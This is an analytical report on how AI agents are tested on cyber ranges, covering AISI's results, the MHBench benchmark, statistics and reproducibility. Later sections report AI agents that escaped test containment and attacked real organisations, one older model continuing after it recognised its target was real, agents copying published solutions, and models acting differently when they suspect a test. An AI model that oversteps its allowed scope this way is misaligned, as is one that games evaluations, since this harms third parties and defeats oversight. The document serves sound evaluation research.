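The most demanding of these tests use a cyber range, an emulated network built for attack and defence exercises. The agent gets a starting point and a goal, such as control of a particular server, and must work out the steps in between. Testers moved to ranges partly because models could already solve nearly all of the simpler tests. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent of a public set of security puzzles on the first try, according to Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), cited in *Dynamic Cyber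 Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026).

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, built a range called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company network. AISI divides the intrusion into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in.

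In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs by any model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps and finishing none of its 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

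A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck among the range's ordinary computers, so AISI warned that its failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

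AISI ran some models more times than others. Three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. AISI's graph shades the area between each model's best and worst runs, which tends to widen as runs are added, so a model with five runs can look more consistent than one with ten even when it is not.

AISI also noted that its ranges had no active defenders, had little of the defensive software that companies often use, and did not penalize agents for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

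### What 3 out of 10 leaves open

For pass/fail results like these, the Wilson interval is a common choice when the counts are small. If an agent finishes a share *p* of *n* attempts, the interval is centred on

(*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

and extends on either side by

*z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96 and *z*² is 3.84. With 3 successes in 10, the centre is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384, or 0.356, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)/1.384, or 0.248. The interval runs from 11 to 60 percent. For 6 successes in 10, it runs from 31 to 83 percent.

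The simpler textbook formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when *p* is near 0 or 1. For an agent that succeeds 12 times out of 12, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the agent always succeeds. Wilson's interval is 76 to 100 percent.

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap from 31 to 60 percent, so the counts on The Last Ones do not show whether the newer one was more reliable there. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives about a 37 percent chance that two equally good agents would differ by at least this much. To detect a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent four times out of five, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

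Cooling Tower adds some evidence, since only the newer checkpoint completed it. AISI took the results together as a sign that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of its abilities. That is probably right, but the doubled score on The Last Ones is weaker support than it looks.

GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint both finished 3 of 10 attempts, but one could still be several times more reliable than the other. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28 percent. For a model that fails all of five attempts, the upper limit is 43 percent. The average number of steps helps because it also uses information from failed attempts.

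All these calculations assume independent attempts. AISI's two blog posts do not describe how the range is reset between attempts, although they refer readers to a more detailed technical paper. Anything left over from an earlier attempt could matter more here than in an ordinary network test, because an agent that found notes from that attempt could skip much of the work.

The intervals also apply only to this range. Another company's network might be much easier or harder, and more attempts on The Last Ones would not show which. Because AISI had only two ranges at the time, it left them out of its estimates of how fast cyber capabilities were growing.

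### Zero Energy

AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved a harder range by December 2026. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no route to that goal planted by its designers.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate groups of Windows accounts and computers, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. The network encrypts or signs its internal traffic and runs software that checks each machine for malicious programs. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

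Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A few runs are enough to distinguish models whose results differ this much. Even if Sol had run only five times, the confidence interval for its success rate would end at 43 percent, below the 76 percent at which GPT-6.2 Astra's begins.

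AISI left the interrupted run out of the count. Counting it as a failure would have changed GPT-6 Astra's interval only slightly, to 65 to 99 percent. The exclusion could affect the timings more. The median GPT-6 Astra run lasted 42.6 hours, and a fault is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, so leaving out interrupted runs tends to make a model look faster.

The choice of which run time to report matters. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in just over five hours, but Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* makes clear that this was its fastest run. The median run took 15.4 hours, about three times as long, and cost $168 in tokens at public prices. At that price, 40 runs would cost under $7,000, so token cost is probably not the main reason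 for the small number of runs.

AISI's own review of the range missed an error in the router's configuration. The agents could reach internal servers from their starting machine, though without passwords, when they should have had to break into the outward-facing servers first. AISI says the models therefore began from a position of "assumed compromise", closer to an intruder who is already inside. The error was a side effect of the platform and was present in every run, so the success rates apply to that starting position, not the one AISI had meant to test.

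AISI plans to correct the router and test agents starting both outside and inside the network. Scores on the new version will not be directly comparable with those on the old one, and reproducing the December result will require the original setup, including the faulty router.

The platform also limited how realistic the range could be. AISI ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords worked badly in that arrangement, so AISI switched it off. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range had no real users, no cloud services, and no people or AI systems responding to alarms.

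AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do, because better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance might improve the results. This is reasonable as a claim about the models in general, but the figures could overestimate how often the models would break into a real company's network, since the router error, the disabled protection and the absence of defenders all made the task easier.

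Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). They also gave no evidence that a model could evade a competent security team. But he noted that the emulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

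According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The 12 runs total more hours than those four days contain, so several copies of the range must have run at once. Someone repeating the test would want to know whether the copies shared hardware.

### MHBench

Academic groups have built ranges that other people can use. The best documented is Carnegie Mellon University's MHBench, which Singer, Lucas and colleagues presented in *Incalmo* (2025) and released with their code. It has 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The group designed ten by hand, drawing on earlier research and public reports of real attacks such as the 2017 Equifax breach, and generated the other 30 with a program. The agent has to copy sensitive data in ten networks and take control of important machines in 30.

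Scripts build the networks on OpenStack, free software for running a private cloud, so another laboratory can in principle rebuild them from a description, as Emulab's users could from a topology file. Singer and colleagues ran five 75-minute trials on each network, with no defenders.

They tested two ways of connecting Anthropic's Sonnet 4 to the network. In the first, the model wrote its own commands. In the second, it chose from five broad tasks, such as scanning the network, and a system called Incalmo carried them out with specialised programs. The model succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks without Incalmo and on 37 with it.

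This result matters to anyone repeating a test because the model's name alone would not have predicted the score. Smaller models with Incalmo also did better than larger ones without it. A description of the experiment should include the software around the model, often called its scaffold, as well as the operating system. AISI used a simple scaffold in its tests of shorter tasks and acknowledged that a stronger one would raise the scores.

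Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if the agent obtains at least one valuable target in at least one of five trials. An agent with a 20 percent chance in each trial would pass this test about 67 percent of the time. They defend the rule by noting that companies judge human testers similarly, and they also publish stricter measures. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks. On nine networks, it obtained every target at least once over the five trials. The scores of 37 of 40 on MHBench and 3 of 10 on The Last Ones therefore measure different things, since AISI counted only attempts that completed every step.

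Running every combination of system, model and network five times could have cost $270,000 and taken 937 days of machine time, so the group compared most of the models on only ten networks.

### Two groups with the same benchmark

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Alias Robotics, also ran agents on MHBench. In eight scenarios, their agent captured 67 of 164 flags, which are hidden pieces of text that prove an agent has reached a particular place. It captured all the flags in the small and medium-sized networks.

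Their agent ran on CAI, an open-source scaffold from Alias Robotics. Singer and colleagues had also tested CAI, in five trials on each of ten MHBench networks, and it obtained nothing. The two groups therefore got very different results from software and a benchmark with the same names.

The later study used a newer version of CAI, reported only as 0.7.4 or later. It also ran different scenarios, allowed 60 minutes instead of 75, and counted flags instead of networks. Models had improved in the meantime. Any of these changes could explain the difference, and the two papers don't contain enough information to separate their effects.

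The benchmark's contents also seem to have changed. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for security testing, lists ten environments of 25 to 50 hosts in the Carnegie Mellon set, while the later version of the paper has 40 environments. One of the scenarios that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used had six hosts, fewer than any of those 40. The benchmark may have grown again, or the two groups may count hosts differently.

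When a test limits the agent's time in minutes, a slow server or a busy connection to the model leaves the agent less time to act, so the speed of the platform affects the score. On the networks where Incalmo obtained every target, it took between 14 and 70 minutes, so its slowest successes would have failed under a 60-minute limit. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens avoids most of this problem, because an agent doesn't use up its token limit while it waits for a slow machine.

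### Ranges with defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mainly wanted to test how an attacking agent performs against an active defender. They ran their agent on each network, first alone and then against a second AI agent that strengthened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. On two MHBench scenarios, one with six hosts and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when alone and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders.

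They also used scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. In a scenario about military intelligence, the attacker took all 16 hosts without a defender and none with one. In a scenario about an ordinary company, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of hosts it took by 45 percent. When a smaller model defended the same company, it made mistakes such as locking itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender.

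These results suggest that scores from undefended ranges could poorly predict performance on defended networks, which supports AISI's and the NCSC's caution. The size of the effect is harder to judge. In one arrangement, the defender had full control of every machine, which few real security teams have on such short notice. In a range with only a few planted weaknesses, a defender that repairs them may leave the attacker nothing to find. Three of the paper's co-authors work for CYBER RANGES, and Alias Robotics makes the smaller defending model, so both companies have an interest in the idea.

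An AI defender also makes the experiment harder to repeat. The defender changes the network and behaves differently on each run, and anyone repeating the experiment also needs its model, instructions and permissions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that each run will be different. They think the approach has a lasting advantage because better models will improve both sides, so the range will not become too easy. This assumes that attack and defence improve at about the same rate.

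### What an outsider can obtain

The table lists what someone would need to repeat the main tests. AISI has a longer technical paper on its ranges, so a dash does not mean that a detail is unpublished.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | MHBench (Singer and colleagues) | CYBER RANGES scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small company, 32 steps | Small company, three groups of Windows accounts | 40 networks, 22–50 hosts | 13 and 16 hosts in the two scenarios above |
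| Platform | – | Nested virtual machines | OpenStack | Commercial platform |
| Defenders | None | Automatic protection only | None | None, then AI agents |
| Ordinary users | – | No real users | – | – |
| Return to starting state | Not in AISI's blog posts | – | Public scripts build the networks | – |
| Runs | 10 for each of the newest models | 12 for each Astra model | 5 per network | – |
| Limit | 100 million tokens | – | 75 minutes | No time limit |
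| Models | Named, with two checkpoints of one | Three named, safeguards off | Ten named | Two defending models named |
| Available to outsiders | No copy offered in AISI's blog posts | – | Yes, public code | No |

A laboratory that cannot get AISI's ranges could commission similar ones. SpecterOps, which helped build them, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and will design others to order, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. An independent test on such a range would be closer to replication than reproduction.

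The model can be harder to obtain than the range. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Singer and colleagues had ordinary public access and could not test OpenAI's GPT-5 because its safeguards blocked the attacks. A university with a perfect copy of Zero Energy might therefore get a score of zero from the public version of a model that succeeded every time in AISI's tests. The university could not use that score to check AISI's result, because the score would reflect the safeguards.

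Where the range cannot be shared, a common difficulty scale might at least make scores easier to compare. *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes one way to score whole operations. It comes from Irregular, a security company that tests agents on CyScenarioBench, its own suite of long scenarios. Such a scale would help only if different people rated the same scenario similarly.

Publishing a range can make later tests on it less reliable. Singer and colleagues expect that future models may train on MHBench now that it is public, and they propose keeping some networks secret as a test set. An agent with Internet access can also look up the answers, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded agents retrieving published solutions during their experiments. AISI ran Zero Energy without Internet access.

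## Argument from precedent: which testbed lessons apply to AI agents

AISI ran Zero Energy without Internet access, and DETERLab had earlier isolated its worms in the same way. Other testbed practices might carry over just as well, but researchers developed them by testing programs such as web servers and TCP senders, which do much the same thing every time. An agent can take a different route through the same network on each attempt, which makes some of the lessons more important than they were for earlier software and others harder to follow.

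### How agents differ from earlier test subjects

An agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words). Every combination attempted the 500 software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark ten times. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and followed different strategies. At temperature zero a model should always choose its most likely next word, yet scores varied at least as much as at higher settings. The researchers attribute this to rounding, parallel processing and the way servers group requests.

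A platform can also start such a divergence. When Emulab's delay node added a millisecond to a packet's round trip, the measured time grew by a millisecond. But if a slow link makes one of an agent's scans time out, the agent may conclude that a machine doesn't exist and spend the next ten hours elsewhere. Sandia's comparison of physical and virtual machines was reassuring, but it used a web client that had almost no decisions to make.

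Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistical model-fitting task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the system stops them before they have written any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch and avoid the problem. The memory limit therefore influences which models score well.

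Many agent tests also record only success or failure, which carries much less information than a transfer rate. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two further figures. Suppose an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* attempts, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the chance that all *k* succeed, are estimated by

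pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent, and its pass^5 is zero. A company worried about an intruder who keeps trying would look at pass@5, and someone who needs an agent to work reliably would look at pass^5. Both estimates come from the same ten runs, so neither is precise.

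Finally, a tester can store a TCP sender on a disk image, but she usually can't store a leading AI model, because it runs on its developer's servers. She has to send requests to those servers, where other customers' requests can slow hers down. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates changed with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it had not measured the effect formally. A developer can set aside machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

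### Checking the network before every run

Emulab's Linktest measured the links of a new network and compared them with what the user had requested. Ranges for agents need a similar check, since their infrastructure fails too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on Dante, a training network with 27 flags, and eight of the runs ended with one flag or none because the connection dropped or a tool hung. They reported the best run and explained the failures. An unexplained average would have led readers to blame the model for these failures.

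A test that tried to reach Zero Energy's internal servers from the agents' starting machine would have exposed the router error before the first run. Edwards and colleagues recommended tests that should fail, and on a range these matter as much as tests that should succeed. The checker should work from the designers' intentions rather than the router's configuration file, for the same reason that Linktest shared no code with the rest of Emulab.

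*AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a benchmark that already applies some of these lessons. It monitors whether its targets are ready, gives each trial its own workspace and copy of the network, and cleans up after each run. It also records how every run ended, so researchers can tell an agent that used up its allowed steps from one that never logged in to the model service.

Deciding what to check is harder on a range than it was on Emulab. Testers can measure whether a link has a delay of 20 milliseconds, but a range must also contain some way for the agent to succeed. The surest way to confirm this is to carry out the intrusion. On The Last Ones, that would take a person about 20 hours and alter the machines. Zero Energy had no planted route, so its designers had no list of steps to confirm. A check at the start is also weak evidence of the range's condition in the fortieth hour of a long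 run. Testers can repeat simple checks during the run, although an agent that watches the network may notice the extra traffic.

### Recording manual steps and versions

The Utah group built its workbench because experimenters forget which commands they typed. An agent's scaffold can log every command and reply automatically, so these records are easier to keep for agents than for people. The records most likely to be missing are about the equipment and the people who set it up.

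*RangeFactory* (2026), which presents a system for building many multi-step ranges, reports one such gap. Its developers did not keep the hardware and runtime versions, and their agents reached the models through remote services, so they treat running time only as a rough measure. But the agents were limited to one hour as well as 300 turns. If a slower machine made some of them run out of time, nobody can now check the versions to find out.

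SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests a useful test of such records. An evaluator that discovers a set-up error three months after a test should be able to tell a customer whether her runs used the faulty configuration. It can if each run's record includes the version, the settings, who approved them and what had changed. Irregular, which tests models for several developers, now plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers, after a misunderstanding about Internet access had serious consequences.

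Even good records may do little to make a test reproducible. Replaying an agent's commands on a rebuilt network can show whether the network responds as it did before, but the agent might choose different commands if it started again. Transcripts of successful intrusions are also hard to publish. Records probably help the tester most, because she can audit her own runs when something turns out to be wrong.

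### Running one agent on two platforms

The Purdue group learned that PC routers were distorting its results only by repeating the same attack on several platforms. Anthropic found a fault in much the same way, when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. Both systems followed the benchmark's published specifications, which did not say how to enforce them.

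Bjarnason and colleagues' results show why everything around the model must stay the same in such a comparison. Devstral-2, one of the three models they tested, solved 63.5 percent of the tasks with a minimal scaffold they had written themselves and 34.9 percent with another group's scaffold. If the second laboratory also brings its own scaffold, a gap this large could easily hide any effect of the platform.

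The larger difficulty is that agents vary so much between identical runs that only large platform effects will be detectable. Across Bjarnason and colleagues' twelve combinations, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by the Bjarnason group's power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of 500 tasks each, and a 1-point gain about 36. On a single range with a pass/fail result, detecting even a difference between 30 and 60 percent pass rates takes about 40 attempts on each side.

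Comparing platforms can therefore reveal a fault like the one on Anthropic's cluster, where many tasks contributed, but it may not reveal smaller effects on a range. It also won't reveal an error that both platforms share, such as Zero Energy's router fault if the second laboratory copied AISI's configuration files.

### Rotating hosts and randomising order

One slow CloudLab server was enough to raise the number of runs a study needed. Abedi and Brecht found that the same system could appear 38 percent faster in one block of trials than in another. Agent tests are vulnerable to the same mistake, because if an evaluator tests last year's model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a busy model service could slow one of them. Anthropic recommends running public benchmarks at several times of day and on several days.

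Commercial testing rarely leaves time to average results over a week. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its evaluations usually have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours and involve at least thousands of simulations, typically of the new model and a baseline. But Irregular could still mix the two models' runs and draw both from the same pool of machines with almost no extra effort.

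For many ranges, though, differences between hosts will matter less than they did on CloudLab. A server that copies memory 5 percent more slowly has little effect on an agent with a token limit but no time limit, and variation between the agent's own runs will usually hide it. The order of runs matters more, because the state of the model service or something left on the range by an earlier run can affect a whole block of attempts. Runs that last 15 hours are hard to interleave finely, but starting the two models' runs at the same time in pairs would be a reasonable substitute, as long as the paired runs don't compete for the same machine.

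### Stating an operating range

Chertov and colleagues showed that an emulated router gives accurate results only until it reaches its own limits. Anthropic ran a similar experiment with agents. It kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied the containers' resources across six levels, from exactly what Terminal-Bench specified to no limit.

Between the specified level and three times that level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the scores changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. From the lowest level to the highest, the success rate rose by 6 points. In a smaller experiment on SWE-bench, five times the memory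 raised scores by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both the resources each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system stops the task, and set the two so that scores at either end agree within the noise. It also suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

But Purdue had a formula and real routers to compare with, and agent testers have no independent source for the right score. Anthropic's operating range is where the score is stable, which may not be where it is realistic. An intruder can rent a large computer, so the generous setting could imitate a real attack better. A later model might also use more memory and leave the old operating range, so testers would have to repeat the calibration for each new generation. The limits that matter most for cyber ranges, such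 as the absence of active defenders, are also hard to vary on a scale the way memory can be.

### Planning for the facility's closure

In January 2023, DeterLab told its users that it was moving to new hardware and software, and promised a smooth transition for their projects (DeterLab, 2023). Users had well over a year before the old facility closed, but someone still had to translate the old experiments.

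An agent test depends on at least two facilities, the range and the service that runs the model. The range alone is hard to keep running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. That benchmark's test environments are simple compared with a company network.

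The model service has no equivalent of an archived disk image. The developer can withdraw a model or alter its safeguards, and an evaluator who tested a version before release may never regain access to it. Models with downloadable weights are an exception. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own machines, so anyone can store exactly what they tested.

A superseded agent is still useful when a range changes, because running it on the range again is the most direct way to find out whether the range has become easier. The old PCs that Utah's operators had kept for reproducing old studies had no such use, and hardly anyone asked for them.

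### Publishing a range

Mahoney and Chan could expose the flaws in the Lincoln recordings only because the laboratory had released them. More openness was nearly always better for testing detectors, but publishing a test range for AI agents can spoil the test, because a later model may train on the range or look up its solution.

The best evidence so far that agents look up solutions comes from coding tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, audited agents' transcripts on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. In 63 percent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, the agent had found the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted Internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

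Copied answers may not explain all of the drop, since agents also use the Internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. Cursor also competes in this market. Still, a drop of 14 to 21 points is larger than anything in Anthropic's tests of memory limits. Sealing the network would also not prevent a model from using a solution it had already learned in training.

Researchers could publish the program that generates a range and keep some of its outputs secret, much as Singer and colleagues propose for MHBench. Outsiders could then inspect the method and build new networks. But a new network might be easier or harder than the old ones, so someone would have to measure its difficulty before comparing scores. Designers could also release a range when they retire it. Critics could then check old results, though too late to correct any decision that had relied on them.

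### Containment and live connectivity

In 2026, several developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real organisations. OpenAI reported in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three scenarios, in which its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no Internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environments, had left the connection open.

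OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further cases in August. One came from the same kind of misconfiguration at Irregular. In the other, AISI had deliberately allowed Internet access so that agents could fetch tools as a real attacker would. The agents were told which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open Internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of its 122 runs. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

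By September, Google had confirmed a similar incident. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular attributed the disclosures from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. She argued that one badly configured environment should raise different concerns than four laboratories losing control of four models. She seems right about the cause, but Irregular traces the issue to one evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three. The Record, a security news site, also noted that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. Without a total, outsiders cannot calculate how often such incidents happen.

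The available figures suggest that it was rare when nobody intended the agents to have Internet access. Irregular puts it at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's evaluation, which gave agents Internet access by design, the rate was 8 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and models differed and many of the runs that Anthropic reviewed may never have had a connection. But the low rates show why a short trial is poor evidence of containment. If something happens once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times out of ten.

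DETERLab avoided the problem by giving up live connectivity, so safety did not depend on anyone predicting what a worm would do. The operators later let some experiments reach the Internet, but they required researchers to describe the experiment and its risk and get permission from staff first, and the system rejected any attempt without approval. Irregular has moved towards DETERLab's original position. According to Semafor, a news outlet, it has cut off Internet access entirely for the models it tests. The company has also argued that some threat scenarios are less realistic without access, since real attackers use the Internet. DETERLab's researchers made the same complaint about strict isolation.

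The compromise that Wroclawski and colleagues proposed is harder to apply to agents. A researcher could limit her own experiment because she knew which behaviour of a worm mattered and roughly what else it would do. An agent's behaviour is what the experiment tests, so the limits have to be on the network, for example a short list of servers that the agent can reach, with copies of the tools it needs. Monitoring is a weak substitute because, as DETERLab's operators found, almost any traffic inside an experiment might be legitimate. Irregular has the same problem with agents whose task is to carry out attacks.

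Telling an agent that it has no Internet access doesn't contain it either, and can make matters worse if it's untrue. Anthropic's models believed that most of the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. In two of the three incidents, the agent had difficulty reaching the simulated target and then looked elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't say whether those targets were faulty. If they were, a simple check before each run might have prevented some of the harm.

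Agents may also recognise a test network, or mistake a real one for a test. In the Lincoln evaluation, detectors could tell attacks from ordinary traffic by a number produced only by the laboratory's layout. An agent can look for such signs deliberately, and in a test it may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere. One of Anthropic's models suspected that it was on the real Internet, then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

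Realism therefore has a drawback that it didn't have with worms. Removing every artificial detail makes a range a better imitation of a company network, but it also teaches the agent that a convincing target may be part of a test. If an agent behaves differently in tests, its score may overstate or understate what it would do on a real network, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

### A rebuilt range with a higher score

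Suppose a laboratory tests an agent on its range in 2026, and the agent finishes 3 of 10 attempts. Two years later the old servers are gone, so the laboratory rebuilds the range on new hardware and runs what it believes is the same agent, which now finishes 7 of 10. The laboratory could not conclude from these scores alone that the new range is easier, or that the developer has improved the model without announcing it.

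Chance could explain the result. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 18 percent of the time. If the laboratory had run 40 attempts each time and counted 12 and 28 successes, the probability would fall below 0.1 percent, and it would be worth looking for other causes.

| Possible cause | Records to compare | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster machines gave the agent more time | Time of each command and reply, and any time limit | Slow the new range to its 2026 speed |
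| The model or scaffold changed | Exact versions, settings and safeguards | Repeat short tasks from 2026 that don't use the range |
| The agent already knew the range | Transcripts in which it uses a name before discovering it | Change the names, passwords and layout |
| The rebuild opened a shortcut | Software versions and a list of which machines could reach which | Close the shortcut and run again |
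| Earlier attempts left something behind | Order of the attempts and starting state of each machine | Rebuild everything between attempts |
| The laboratory counted differently | Every run, including interrupted ones, with the reason for leaving any out | Recount both sets by one rule |

The increase may have more than one cause, so finding a shortcut wouldn't prove that it produced all of it. The table also depends on records from 2026, which nobody can create in 2028. A laboratory that saved only the score and the model's name could still run most of the further tests, but would have little to compare the results with.

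The best protection is to run the same agent on both ranges before switching off the old range. If its successes rise from 12 in 40 to 28 in 40 while the model, scaffold and settings stay the same, the change in range or equipment is probably responsible. If the score hardly changes, a later increase more likely comes from the model. This is like running one piece of software on two testbeds, and it requires the laboratory to pay for both ranges for a few weeks.

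If the overlap is impossible, the laboratory could keep a reference agent whose weights it can store, and run it in both years. Suppose the reference agent finishes 10 of 40 attempts in 2026 and 11 of 40 in 2028, while the hosted agent rises from 12 to 28. The range has probably not become easier in general, so a change in the hosted model is the more likely explanation. But agents choose different routes, and the weaker reference agent might never find a shortcut that the stronger one always uses. The laboratory would have to read the transcripts of the successful runs to rule that out.

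### The 2026 Dagstuhl seminar

Researchers met from 11 to 16 October 2026 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss how the testbed and cyber range communities might learn from each other. DETERLab's Terry Benzel organised the seminar with Maria Leitner, Olaf Maennel and Teodor Sommestad. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Cyber Security Experimentation Beyond Exercises and Cyber Ranges* lists 26 participants, including Mirkovic and Balenson of the SPHERE team.

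The organisers started from the view that the two communities use similar technology, mostly virtual machines, but often develop their infrastructure in isolation. SPHERE similarly said that testbeds and ranges "often operate in separate worlds". The seminar's description gives the example of intrusion detection, where an experiment on a detection system may depend on the people who read its alarms, and an exercise that trains those people also produces data about the system. Each community could use the data the other collects.

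The participants were to discuss what makes a simulated network rigorous enough for science, how to make such networks easier to find and reuse, and how AI will transform them. The organisers wrote this description before the meeting, so it gives their reasons for holding it, not the participants' conclusions. They were thinking mainly of experiments and of exercises for human staff, and didn't mention tests of AI agents, although those tests now have much in common with both.

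Exercise designers want variety, because an exercise loses its value if the trainees have seen the scenario before, while a researcher comparing two systems wants the same network every time. Agent testers have to keep a range constant to compare models, but also change it to keep models from learning the answers. A shared system could help if it could generate new networks of known difficulty.
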